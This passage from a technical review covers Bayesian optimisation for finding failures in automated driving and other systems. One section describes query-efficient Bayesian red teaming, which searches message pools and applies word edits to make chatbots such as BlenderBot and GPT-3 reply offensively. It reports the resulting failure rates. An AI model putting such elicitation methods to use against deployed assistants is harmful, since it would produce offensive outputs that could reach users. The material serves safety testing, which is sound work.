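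Having many parameters also makes the computation harder. Wherever the surrogate has returned to its prior, every scenario has the same predicted mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same acquisition score, so the program searching for the best score has no gradient to follow. Searches with many parameters also tend to need many tests, and going from 1,000 tests to 20,000 multiplies the time needed to fit the surrogate by 8,000.

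### GUARD from one parameter to five

The difficulty already appears with the number of parameters that driving studies use. Tu and colleagues simplified GUARD's ten scenarios by fixing some of the five parameters, leaving one to four free, and kept the number of bins for the competing methods roughly constant. About 1,000 bins can divide each parameter's range into about 32 intervals when there are two parameters, but only four intervals when there are five, so the width of a bin grows from 3% of each range to 25%.

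The methods that use bins performed well with one or two parameters, but as the number rose to five, their accuracy and the share of failures they found dropped much further than GUARD's. As the number of tests increased from 200 to 1,000, all the methods labelled more of the space. GUARD also gradually became more accurate, but the other methods' accuracy improved slowly or not at all because the width of the bins limited it.

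HiddenGems has an extra problem, since its surrogate must make a prediction for every bin after every test. Its original 33 values per parameter would give 39 million bins with five parameters. With six values per parameter, which gives 7,776 bins, it took about as long to run as GUARD.

Tu and colleagues call their five-parameter scenarios high-dimensional, but in optimisation research the term usually means at least 20 parameters. GUARD already missed a large part of the failing space with five parameters, and the experiments did not test scenarios with more.

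### Older remedies and what they assume

Before 2024, most methods for handling many parameters assumed that the function had some simplifying structure. Hvarfner and colleagues point out that these assumptions all bring the tests closer together in the model, so that one result carries more information about another.

Random embeddings are meant for problems in which only a few directions in the parameter space affect the result. The program draws a random matrix A with one row per parameter and, for example, four columns. It then searches over four numbers z and runs the scenario x = Az. This could suit a driving scenario in which two cars' speeds affect the result only through their difference, because those two parameters then amount to one direction. If more than four directions affect the result, a failure may lie outside the slice that the program searches.

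Some embedding methods have also benefited from the choice of test problem. Tang and colleagues left one such method, BAxUS, out of two comparisons because its starting tests happened to land very close to the best possible point.

Sparse priors assume that only a few of the named parameters matter. SAASBO, the best-known example, initially assumes that most parameters have very long length scales, and shortens one only when the results support this. In the comparison by Hvarfner and colleagues, SAASBO did best on average on artificial functions in which only four or six parameters had any effect. It is slow, though, because it averages over many possible sets of length scales. Papenmeier and colleagues limited it to 500 tests per run and stopped any run that took more than 72 hours.

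Additive models assume that few parameters interact. They write the function as a sum of smaller ones, such as

f(x) = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₃, x₄) + …

In the simplest additive model, each term has one parameter, so with 20 parameters the surrogate learns 20 curves instead of one surface in 20 dimensions. This assumes that the parameters don't interact, which seems a poor assumption for driving, since GUARD found less than half as much of the failing space with added kernels as with multiplied ones.

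Trust-region methods search locally, on the assumption that this is good enough. One such method, TuRBO, searches inside a box around the best point so far, enlarging the box after a run of successes and shrinking it after a run of failures. With more than 20 parameters, it also changes only about 20 of them at a time. This may be enough for a tester who wants one failure, but by design it leaves most of the space untested.

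### Length scales that grow with the number of parameters

Hvarfner and colleagues kept the standard method and mainly changed the prior on the length scales. Because the typical distance between scenarios grows with the square root of d, they made the expected length scale grow at the same rate. Each length scale has a log-normal prior:

log ℓᵢ ~ N(√2 + ½ log d, 3)

where 3 is the variance. The most probable length scale is then about 0.2√d, which is 0.5 for six parameters, 0.9 for 20 and 16 for 6,392. At these values, the correlation between two scenarios at the typical distance is 0.14 however many parameters there are. The tests can still shorten or lengthen any of the length scales.

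The researchers tried this on five problems with 124 to 6,392 parameters, including designing a lighter car and controlling simulated walking robots. They ran most methods 20 times on each problem. The standard method with the new prior was best on three problems and second on the other two. On the robot problem where it came second, the best method had an advantage because it started its tests near the centre of the space.

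A second set of problems had five tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft and pushing objects with a robot. These tasks had 6 to 32 parameters, which is closer to the size of a driving scenario. The new prior did at least as well as an older one on all five and much better on four.

The improvement did not depend on identifying which parameters matter. In a problem with 388 parameters, three are known to be especially important, but after 250 tests the fitted length scales did not consistently distinguish them from the others.

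Hvarfner and colleagues also challenged a common belief that expected improvement wastes tests at the edges when the surrogate has little information. They proved that it does the opposite. Suppose the results so far are uncorrelated under the model, and the candidate correlates with at most one of them. If the best result is b prior standard deviations better than the prior mean, the correlation ρ between the next test and the best one must satisfy

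ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ b

With b = 1, ρ is at least 0.54, so the next test is within 1.1 length scales of the worst scenario found so far. With 20 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, that is a distance of at most 0.55, while two random scenarios are typically 1.8 apart. The search therefore stays near that worst scenario. Expected improvement already tends to cluster its tests around a known failure, and a poorly informed surrogate increases this clustering.

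BoTorch has since made the new prior its default. A safety tester who accepts the default therefore assumes a smoother system with each parameter added to the scenario, possibly without noticing.

### Vanishing slopes and local search

Papenmeier and colleagues asked why such a simple change worked so well, and traced many earlier failures to the way the program fits the length scales. The program starts with a guess and improves it step by step, following the slope of the likelihood. In one experiment with 1,000 parameters and ten tests, the guess was 0.69, a common software default, and it had not changed after 500 steps. At that length scale, the experiment's Matérn 5/2 kernel gives two scenarios at the typical distance a correlation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a small change in the length scale has no measurable effect on the likelihood.

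Their remedy is to start the length scale at √d/10, which is 3.2 for 1,000 parameters. This raises the correlation at the typical distance to about 0.004, which is still small but enough for the program to detect a slope.

The search for the best acquisition score can stall in the same way. Papenmeier and colleagues measured how far this search moved from its starting points, and in many cases it did not move at all. The program then runs one of its random starting scenarios, so a tester who thinks the tests are chosen using the surrogate is really getting random search. Starting some of the searches near the best tests so far prevents this, although it makes the method more local.

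They compared several versions on four problems. Their method, which combines the new starting value with the local starting points, came first once, second twice and fourth once. The prior of Hvarfner and colleagues came first twice, second once and fourth once. The old starting value of 0.69 worked adequately with 124 and 180 parameters. With 888 and 6,392 parameters, however, it made poor progress, and its tests were as spread out as those of random search.

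Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that success with around 1,000 parameters comes from local search rather than from an accurate surrogate model. Two of their other results are reasons to interpret the benchmarks cautiously.

In the first case, the function had only two parameters and a length scale of 0.025. The surrogate had the correct length scale from the start, yet after 100 tests expected improvement was still searching locally and had not found the best point. For a cut-in with gaps from 5 to 55 metres, a length scale of 0.025 would correspond to 1.25 metres of gap. A system whose behaviour changes over such small differences is hard to search even with two parameters.

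Second, two popular benchmarks are easier than they look. Only about 31 of the 124 parameters in the car-design problem had much influence on the best solutions, as did about 69 of 180 in a problem based on DNA data. For most of the remaining parameters, the best values lay at the end of the range, where a surrogate with long length scales finds them easily.

### A nearly linear model does just as well

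If the surrogate doesn't need to be accurate, it may not need to be flexible either. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* with the simplest useful surrogate, a linear function of the parameters. With 6,392 parameters, 1,000 tests are too few to determine the slope for every parameter, so they give little basis for fitting a more complicated model.

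An ordinary linear surrogate fails because its predictions are most extreme at the edges of the parameter ranges and its uncertainty grows with distance from the centre. Most acquisition functions therefore always choose a scenario with at least one parameter at the end of its range. On two of the problems, almost all the tests were at corners, where every parameter is at an end of its range.

The paper's solution is to place the scenarios on a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre. The program divides each parameter by its length scale and by a common factor that grows with √d, which gives a vector z. It then computes

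P(z) = (2z, |z|² − 1) / (|z|² + 1)

and uses the kernel b₀ + b₁ P(z)ᵀP(z′), where b₀ and b₁ are positive weights that add up to 1. The first part of P(z) is a vector with d entries and the second is a single number, so the model has only one more feature than an ordinary linear function.

With this change, the linear surrogate matched the best existing methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters. Adding curved terms up to the fifth power made almost no difference. The model is also much faster with many tests, because its fitting time grows in proportion to the number of tests. On molecule-design problems with 20,000 tests, it beat a method that approximates an ordinary Gaussian process.

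The most important experiment for safety testing compares the surrogates' predictions. Doumont and colleagues fitted each surrogate to 400 evenly spread points and then predicted another 100. The squared-exponential surrogate was generally more accurate than either linear one. When they instead used 400 tests chosen by a search and predicted the next 100 in the same search, all the surrogates did about equally well. This may be because the search stays in a small area, where almost any smooth function is close to linear. A surrogate can therefore be very good at finding one low point even if it predicts the rest of the space poorly.

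### One length scale for all parameters

Tang and colleagues tried another simplification, Iso-BO, which keeps the squared-exponential kernel and the √d prior but uses one length scale for all parameters. It therefore estimates how quickly results change overall, but not which parameters matter more.

They tested Iso-BO on artificial functions with 100 parameters that had different length scales, so its single shared length scale was wrong by design. They ran each method ten times, with 1,000 tests per search. When the differences between parameters were mild or moderate, Iso-BO still found better points than the version with 100 separate length scales. Its predictions on unseen data were also better. The errors from estimating 100 length scales badly did more harm than the error from using one stable estimate for all parameters.

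Separate length scales performed better when the differences were extreme, with true length scales drawn from a range whose upper end was 199 times its lower end. Results on six more realistic problems were mixed. Iso-BO had its clearest gains on three of them, while a problem with 388 parameters somewhat favoured separate length scales.

A single length scale shared by all parameters may well be a poor choice for driving scenarios, because some parameters can matter much more than others. In the pedestrian study by Batsch and colleagues, for example, the car's speed mattered far more than the radar settings. GUARD gives more direct evidence. When Tu and colleagues replaced its five kernels with a single kernel that treated all parameters alike, the share of failing space it found fell from 58.9% to 51.6% in one of their tables and to 36.8% in another. GUARD's 1,000 tests form almost 500,000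 pairs, which is plenty for fitting five length scales. A shared length scale makes more sense for a tester with 50 parameters and 100 tests.

### A common benchmark

Each of these papers used its own comparison, and software details can change the outcome. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared set of checked implementations to reduce this problem. It compared six methods and random search on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, using 20 random starts for each. Most searches had 1,000 tests.

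The standard method with the √d prior did not benefit from added trust regions on the problems tested. Removing the local starting points for its acquisition search also made no difference, probably because long length scales and a numerically stable form of expected improvement already give the search a slope to follow. This seems to conflict with the advice of Papenmeier and colleagues, who recommend such starting points. TuRBO still needed them, because it can only choose from a list of candidates and can't improve them by following a slope.

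The methods ranked in nearly the same order on all six problems. But on each of three artificial functions from other papers, a different method performed best by a wide margin, so researchers could make almost any method look good by choosing functions that suit it.

The paper also found weak or faulty versions of the standard method in recent comparisons. In the code accompanying one 2026 paper, the acquisition search began from 3 candidates instead of 1,024, and the program compared results on two different scales. That paper's first author replied that some of these differences, including the mismatched scales, were not in the code behind the published results. In either case, a claim that a new method beats Bayesian optimisation means little without details of the version it beat.

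Another experiment reduced the computation needed to handle 20,000 tests by fitting the surrogate to only the last 100. This was competitive with a much more complicated method and often needed far fewer rounds of testing. It worked because a search for one good point can discard most earlier results, but a tester mapping the failures needs to keep them.

### From one good point to every failure

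The new results are encouraging for falsification. If a scenario has 50 parameters and its metric falls gradually towards failure, a tester has good reason to try the standard method with the √d prior. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the benchmarks is a safety test. The simulated robots are probably the closest, but their score improves gradually as the robot walks better, while a planner's criticality metric may stay flat until just before a crash.

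Mapping the failures is a different task, because the surrogate must be accurate for scenarios far from the worst one. A linear surrogate is unsuitable because its prediction halfway between two tests is the average of its predictions for them. If it exactly fits passes at gaps of 10 and 20 metres, it must also predict a pass at 15 metres, even if the braking fails there. The version on a sphere can represent one isolated failure region, because a flat cut through a sphere produces a single cap. It cannot represent two separate regions, and it changes too gradually to fit a deep, narrow one.

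Longer length scales are risky for the same reason. Suppose the cut-in were part of a 20-parameter scenario and the length scale for its gap were the prior's most probable value, 0.92 of the range, or about 46 metres. If two otherwise identical tests had gaps of 10 and 20 metres, the surrogate's standard deviation halfway between them would be less than 2 centimetres, compared with 35 centimetres for a length scale of 10 metres. Results of 2 and 4 metres would not fit such a long length scale, so refitting would shorten it. But if the car passed both tests with nearly equal results, the length scale would stay long, and the surrogate would predict with near certainty that the car is safe at 15 metres.

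A short length scale avoids false confidence but requires too many tests to cover the whole space. At a length scale of 10 metres, six evenly spaced tests were enough for the gap alone, but six values for each of 20 parameters would require nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ tests. The prior of Hvarfner and colleagues avoids this only by assuming that the function is simple enough to need fewer tests. A benchmark that measures only the best point found can't show whether that assumption was wrong elsewhere.

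Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods should do better when the tester knows that the problem has the structure those methods assume. For a safety map, that knowledge should come from the design of the system. For example, if engineers know that a planner considers only the nearest three vehicles, they can give the fourth vehicle's parameters a long length scale. Good benchmark results are a much weaker reason to use a sparse or additive model.

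A tester who needs only a failure rate can still use random sampling, whose error doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Importance sampling may need fewer runs, but its proposal distribution becomes harder to design with each extra parameter.

### Leaving parameters out

The most direct remedy is to search over fewer parameters. Sensitivity analysis helps to decide which ones to keep by dividing the variance of the result among them. The first-order index of parameter xᵢ measures its effect on its own, and the total index also includes its interactions with other parameters:

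first-order index = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

total index = E[Var(f | all parameters except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The 42% that Batsch and colleagues gave for the car's speed is a first-order index. A tester could use the surrogate to estimate both first-order and total indices, then drop every parameter with a low total index. But the surrogate must already be reasonably accurate, which is a problem when the tester wants to drop parameters because there are too many to model. The fitted length scales can't replace the indices, since they failed to identify the three important parameters among 388.

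A parameter with a low index can also be dangerous. In a scenario with 20 parameters, for example, the minimum distance might have a variance of 4 square metres, nearly all of it due to the gap and the speeds. Another parameter is the angle of the sun, which is low enough to blind the camera over a fifth of its range. This matters only in a twentieth of the range of gaps, where it reduces the minimum distance by 3 metres and causes a crash.

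These crashes fill 1% of the space. The first-order index of the sun's angle is 9 × 0.05² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.09%, and its total index is 9 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 4 = 1.8%. A tester who drops every parameter with an index below 5% would drop the sun's angle. If they then fixed the sun high in the sky, further tests could not find these crashes.

The tester could calculate the indices for the pass-or-fail result instead of the minimum distance. If these crashes were the only failures, the total index of the sun's angle would rise to 81%. But 100 random tests would produce only one such crash on average, so estimating this index would take far more runs than the first screening.

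Letting the dropped parameters vary at random from test to test is safer than fixing them, because failures that depend on them can still occur. The surrogate treats their effect as noise and has fewer length scales to fit. In the example, about one in five tests in the dangerous range of gaps would end in a crash. The tester would see very different results from nearly identical scenarios, which is a reason to put the sun's angle back into the search.

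## Can the method search scenarios that are not a short list of numbers?

Most of Bayesian optimisation works unchanged for scenarios that have no list of parameters, such as a message to a chatbot, a camera image or another driver's whole path through a junction. However, the tester cannot drop parameters from these scenarios, and has to give the kernel a way to measure the distance between any two of them.

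### Why the kernel needs a distance

Suppose an aircraft detector has to work in clear weather, heavy rain, snow, fog and thunderstorms, and a program numbers these 1 to 5. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, clear weather would have a correlation of 0.61 with heavy rain. Heavy rain would have a correlation of only 0.01 with thunderstorms, even though thunderstorms usually bring heavy rain. How much the surrogate used results from one kind of weather to predict another would depend on the order of the list.

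A common remedy is to give each category its own parameter, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if not. Any two kinds of weather are then equally far apart, with a correlation of 0.37 at the same length scale. This removes the false order, but it assumes that heavy rain is no more like a thunderstorm than like fog.

Traffic behaviour consists of numbers, but there are far too many of them. At ten steps per second, nine seconds of steering and acceleration for one car take about 180 values. Comparing two runs step by step is also misleading, because braking half a second later changes many of the values but may barely change the outcome. Text has the reverse problem, since two sentences can differ by one word and have opposite meanings.

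### Turning each case into a vector

The usual approach is to convert each case u into a vector, called an embedding, and run an ordinary Gaussian process on the vectors. The kernel then uses the distance between two embeddings instead of the distance between two lists of parameters.

For text, the vector normally comes from a neural network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Sinha and colleagues applied the same idea to recorded driving, summarising each recording in 12 numbers.

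The surrogate now assumes that cases with similar vectors produce similar test results. There is some physical reason to expect this of cut-ins with gaps of 20 and 21 metres, but for embeddings it depends on the network that computes them, which was usually trained for another purpose. If the vector records the positions of the cars but not the sun, a recording with blinding sun and one without it could have identical vectors. The surrogate would then treat them as two runs of the same scenario, and further tests could not correct this.

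An embedding also works in only one direction, from case to vector. The tester therefore needs either a pool of existing cases to choose from or a generative model that turns any vector into a new case. Searching the input vectors of such a model is called latent-space search.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, a 2026 study of driving and robot tasks, also defines neighbouring scenarios by their features. Its method runs some candidates on a proxy system that takes fewer resources to run, to help choose which candidates to run on the real system.

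### Bayesian red teaming

Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) searches for many different messages that make a chatbot reply offensively. A separate classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counts as a failure.

The tester first collects a pool of messages from dialogue datasets, or has a language model write them, and computes an embedding for every message. The search then follows the usual loop, starting from a random sample of messages, using a Matérn kernel and testing a batch of new messages in each round.

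Sentence embeddings usually have hundreds of components, which makes the whole space hard to search. The program avoids this difficulty by scoring only the messages in the fixed pool. Fitting the surrogate to every result would become slow after thousands of queries, so the program fits it to a widely spaced subset.

The acquisition function rewards variety through the objective

L(u) = f(u) − λ g(u)

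Here f(u) is the classifier's score, and g(u) measures how much wording the message shares with the failures found so far. The program can compute g exactly without querying the chatbot, so the surrogate only has to predict f. Subtracting λg lowers the predicted mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The program adjusts λ during the search to keep the failures varied.

Lee and colleagues also change the reference value in expected improvement. In the ordinary version, a new test must produce a worse failure than any so far, which is why tests bunch together. Their version caps past scores at zero when computing the reference, so any new failure can count as an improvement.

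In an invented example, the worst reply so far scored 0.9. One candidate message resembles the one that produced that reply and has a predicted score of 0.85 ± 0.1. Another is unlike any message tested and has a predicted score of 0.4 ± 0.2.

| Version of expected improvement | Similar message | New kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Past scores capped at zero | 0.85 | 0.40 |
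| Capped, with penalties of 0.8 and 0.3 for shared wording and a reference of −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The cap cuts the similar message's advantage from a factor of 50 to a factor of two, and the penalty then reverses the order.

### What the surrogate added

The main experiment sent 20,000 messages to BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from 2020. Language models wrote the Bloom and OPT pools, and the other three came from dialogue datasets. The table shows the percentage of messages that got an offensive reply. The last column is an estimate of the highest percentage that any search confined to the pool could reach, calculated by multiplying the random failure rate by the size of the pool.

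| Pool | Random | GP | Sorted by classifier | GP and classifier | GP with word edits | Limit of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1 million) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 39.1 | 40 |
| OPT (500,000) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 44.0 | 6 |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 9 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 79 |

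The search found two to thirteen times as many failures as random choice. The third column shows a baseline that is harder to beat, which uses no surrogate and sends the 20,000 messages that the classifier rates as most offensive in themselves. This baseline beat the plain Gaussian process on three of the five pools. It requires running the classifier on the whole pool, but that takes little computation compared with querying a chatbot.

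Giving the surrogate the classifier's rating as an extra input worked at least as well as sorting by it on every pool, though on two of them the difference was 0.3 points or less. The benefit was clearer on GPT-3, a language model also from 2020, which was given text to continue. With 10,000 queries, random choice produced toxic text 34.1% of the time, sorting 24.0%, and the Gaussian process with the rating 59.1%. Unlike a fixed sort, a surrogate can learn from the results how much weight to give the rating.

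Word edits made the largest difference. The search uses one Gaussian process to predict which message in the pool would fail most badly after a few word replacements, and a second to choose the replacements. The ConvAI2 pool contains roughly 1,300 failing messages, but the search with edits found about 8,800 failures because it could create messages outside the pool. These were as varied as the failures from the search without edits, by the shared-wording measure, though differently worded messages may still expose the same fault.

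When tests come from a fixed pool, choosing them well also helps less as the budget grows. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared four adaptive strategies with uniform and random choice on a set of 824 trials, weighting each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, the best strategy found 86.1% of the weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, compared with 24.9% for uniform choice. With 700 trials, the adaptive strategies found nearly all of them, while uniform and random choice found 81% to 82%.

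The chatbot results have two further weaknesses. First, because the search looks for high classifier scores, it may collect messages that the classifier has scored wrongly. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold or human judges. Second, the chatbots tested are old. They included BlenderBot, GPT-3 and two chatbots built on GPT-3.5. For one of the GPT-3.5 chatbots, the failure rate rose from 10.7% with random choice to 40.4% with the Gaussian process, but these figures don't show how often current assistants fail. If current assistants fail much less often, the first random sample may contain no failures, and the surrogate would have to learn from small differences between harmless replies.

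### Letting a language model propose the cases

A language model can propose cases instead of choosing them from a pool. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) used one to find the conditions in which an image-recognition system fails. The tester defines several categories, each with a list of keywords. For each test, the language model picks one keyword per category, and the program turns the resulting description into an image and records whether the system passes or fails.

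A separate Gaussian process for each category tracks the results, using embeddings of the keywords. In a set fraction of tests, such as one in ten, the program overrides the language model and runs a case the Gaussian processes select. At the end, the language model uses the keywords to summarise the failures.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. The researchers trained a classifier without any sevens, without anything coloured cyan, or without ten random pairs of digit and colour. The method worked much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when random pairs were, because random pairs gave the language model no pattern to follow. Using one surrogate per category probably also hurt performance on the random pairs, because such a surrogate can represent "sevens fail" but not "only green threes fail".

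The search did better with the missing colour than with the missing digit because the embeddings of the digits were closer together than those of the colours. The words "seven" and "eight" have similar meanings, but the classifier distinguishes digits by shape. A failure on 7 therefore raised the predicted chance of failure for the other digits more than it should have.

The second experiment tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather gave 1,440 combinations, and GPT-4o generated the images. Overriding the language model with the Gaussian processes found failures faster than overriding it with random cases, and found many more failures than the language model alone. Making the surrogate optional for the language model worked worse than both kinds of override, partly because the language model could repeat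 earlier tests.

Martin and colleagues claim that the override guarantees coverage of every combination, but they also warn that it can miss isolated failures. The paper's algorithm selects the case with the highest predicted failure likelihood, weighted by how common the case is, and this does not guarantee full coverage. Random overrides would eventually cover every combination, but if one test in ten were random and repeats were allowed, covering all 1,440 would take about 113,000 tests in total. Running each combination once, at a minute per test, would take one day.

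Minimum distance and pass/fail results also leave out why a test failed. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual cost functions for overlooking the causes and variety of failures. Their method builds its surrogate from an expert's feedback and prioritises failures of different kinds. They say the expert can be a person or a language model, and they applied the method to robotic manipulation and automated driving. The method could distinguish two crashes with the same minimum distance but different causes, provided the expert judges the causes correctly.

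### Searching the goals of simulated drivers

In driving, a generative model can turn a few numbers into a whole manoeuvre. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ProSim, a traffic simulator trained on recorded driving. The tester gives a simulated driver a goal position on the map, and ProSim generates the driver's route there, including reactions to other cars. The search therefore has two parameters for each simulated driver, instead of the 180 values in a nine-second manoeuvre.

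The tested planner had to change to the right-hand lane of a motorway. It assumed that other cars would stay in their lanes at constant speed. For each of three starting positions of the other car, the team ran 75 tests chosen by Bayesian optimisation and 75 taken from a Sobol sequence.

| Starting position of the other car | Collisions, Sobol | Collisions, Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
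| Front right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

A Sobol sequence is a fair baseline, and the search found more collisions from every starting position. But the team ran only one search per position and counted failing tests instead of distinct failures. In the first two cases, the main problem was that the other car braked and the planner had left too little room. In the third, the other car overtook and moved into the right-hand lane first. Mondelli and colleagues report that the search's tests were about as varied as the Sobol tests, but that is an average over all 75 runs, so the collisions alone could still be very similar.

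The simulator also limits what the search can find. Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that goal positions don't cover drunk, distracted or panicking drivers, and that a simulator trained on ordinary traffic is poor at producing behaviour unlike its training data. A planner might fail only when another driver does something ProSim would never generate, and no choice of goal would reveal that failure.

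### Generators trained to cause failures

Much of the 2026 work on driving scenarios trains a model to produce dangerous traffic directly, without a Gaussian process. One reason is that popular simulators still control other vehicles with simple rules or by replaying recordings (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). Many of the newer models use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward.

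In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) generate the starting scene instead of the behaviour. They found that the recorded car never moves in 20% of recordings in a large Waymo dataset, and that 30% begin with no other road user within 10 metres. Their diffusion model, AdvScene, produces a scene by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After training on ordinary traffic, it learns where to insert one extra road user through reinforcement learning, with rewards for collisions and near misses in simulation.

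Time to collision fell below 3 seconds in 5.64% of AdvScene's scenes, compared with 1.26% of recorded ones. About half of that increase came from a simple condition that gave the tested car a destination more than 25 metres away. Collisions in which the tested car was at fault rose from 0.15% to 0.97%.

In a test with one pair of driving models, the untrained version needed about eight scenes to match the danger of one from the trained version. That comparison leaves out the simulations used for training. A single training batch contains 128 scenes, more than many Bayesian searches run in total, and would take over two hours on a simulator that needs a minute per run. Training for 100 batches, or 12,800 runs, would save simulations overall only if the tester then used more than about 1,800 scenes from the trained version. Training was practical for Wu and colleagues because their simulator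 was very fast. They also report that a model trained against one driving policy doesn't transfer to unseen ones.

Reinforcement learning can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when another car swerves across at the last moment. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates at every step whether the tested car could still escape by braking or moving sideways, and trains the other vehicle to keep an escape possible.

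Ordinary parameter searches would benefit from the same check. In the two-parameter cut-in, the most extreme scenario has a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, even if it reacts instantly, so a crash in that scenario is weak evidence of a software fault.

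ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3% of runs on a standard set of eight driving situations, compared with 83.1% for the next best method. But the three tested controllers were simple and took only four numbers as input, one of which indicated whether a vehicle was ahead. In a separate test on left turns, the collision rates were 15% and 16% for two neural-network planners and 11% for the simulator's built-in autopilot. Ruan and colleagues also retrained one of the simple controllers on the dangerous scenarios, which cut its collision rate on unseen routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues include Bayesian optimisation in their main comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which approach finds more failures for the same number of runs.

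### Runs, realism and traceability

| Approach | Simulator runs or queries | Limit on realism | What the tester can trace a failure to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP on chosen parameters | Tens to about 1,000 | Hand-written behaviour of other road users | A range of named parameters |
| GP on a pool of messages | 5,000 to 20,000 | The contents of the pool | A message, but no named cause |
| Language model with a GP per category | At most 1,440 without repeats | Generated images | A combination of keywords |
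| GP on goal positions | 75 per starting position | Behaviour the simulator has learned | An area of the map |
| Trained scene generator | Training runs, in batches of 128 | Closeness to recorded traffic | One saved scene |

A developer can replay any failure in the table if the program saves the case and all its random settings. Describing the failures nearby is harder. A range such as "gaps from 14 to 16 metres" can go straight into a bug report or a safety requirement. If the region is in a space of several hundred unnamed numbers, the tester would first have to examine failures from it, work out what they have in common, and check that guess with new tests.

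Also, only some of these methods can support an estimate of the failure probability. Sinha and colleagues could estimate a rate because their pool consisted of recorded driving, which they treated as the operational distribution. Messages written by a language model have no such link to real use, and the 5.64% for AdvScene describes a generator trained to produce adversarial scenes. Importance sampling could correct for this in principle, but it needs each scene's probability under both the generator and real traffic, and neither is easy to calculate for a scene from a diffusion model.

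## If the search finds no failure, is the system safe?

A search may find no failure because the system has none, or because the search never tested the scenarios in which the system fails. Under strong assumptions, a Gaussian process can rule out the second possibility and certify a whole logical scenario from a limited number of tests. But test results alone can't confirm the main assumption, so a search without failures is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if that assumption were known to hold.

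### The case for yes

Infinitely many untested scenarios lie between any two tests, so a certificate needs a limit on how much the result can change between them. The kernel can provide one. Suppose that the metric f differs from its prior mean m by a weighted sum of kernel-shaped bumps centred on points cᵢ:

f(x) − m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, cᵢ)

Functions of this form, and the limits of such sums, make up the kernel's function class, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function in the class has a size, called its norm:

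norm² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The norm is large if the function changes a lot within one length scale. If the norm is at most B and the simulator has no noise, then every scenario satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B σ(x)

In the cut-in example, six tests spaced 10 metres apart cover gaps from 5 to 55 metres, and the prediction's standard deviation is at most 0.35 metres throughout that range. With B = 5, the prediction is wrong by at most 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 metres at any gap. If the predicted minimum distance is at least 2.75 metres everywhere, the six tests are enough to show that no gap in the range can lead to a distance below 1 metre.

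With a noisy simulator, the bound can hold only with a chosen probability 1 − δ. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that with this probability, the error is at most √β σ(x) for all scenarios and all numbers of tests at once, where

β = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of the next test and γ is the maximal information gain, the most that t tests could reveal about the function. For t = 100, δ = 0.05, B = 5 and γ = 10, the multiplier √β is 1,148. Even where the surrogate's standard deviation is 1 centimetre, the interval would extend more than 11 metres either side of the prediction.

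Later bounds are much tighter. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point to a result in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. If the noise is no worse than normal noise with the variance the model assumes, the multiplier becomes

B + √(2(I + ln(1/δ)))

where I is the information gain of the tests actually run. With I = 10 and the other values unchanged, this is 10.1. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, give a tight bound that holds with certainty when the noise has a known limit, and that also covers systems with several outputs. The large constants of 2009 are therefore no longer the main obstacle.

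### How the information gain grows

The information gain grows slowly if each test also reveals a lot about nearby scenarios. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, derived the growth rates below, where t is the number of tests. The Matérn columns leave out logarithmic factors.

| Parameters | Squared exponential | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 |
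|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (log t)³ | t^0.29 | t^0.40 |
| 5 | (log t)⁶ | t^0.50 | t^0.63 |
| 20 | (log t)²¹ | t^0.80 | t^0.87 |

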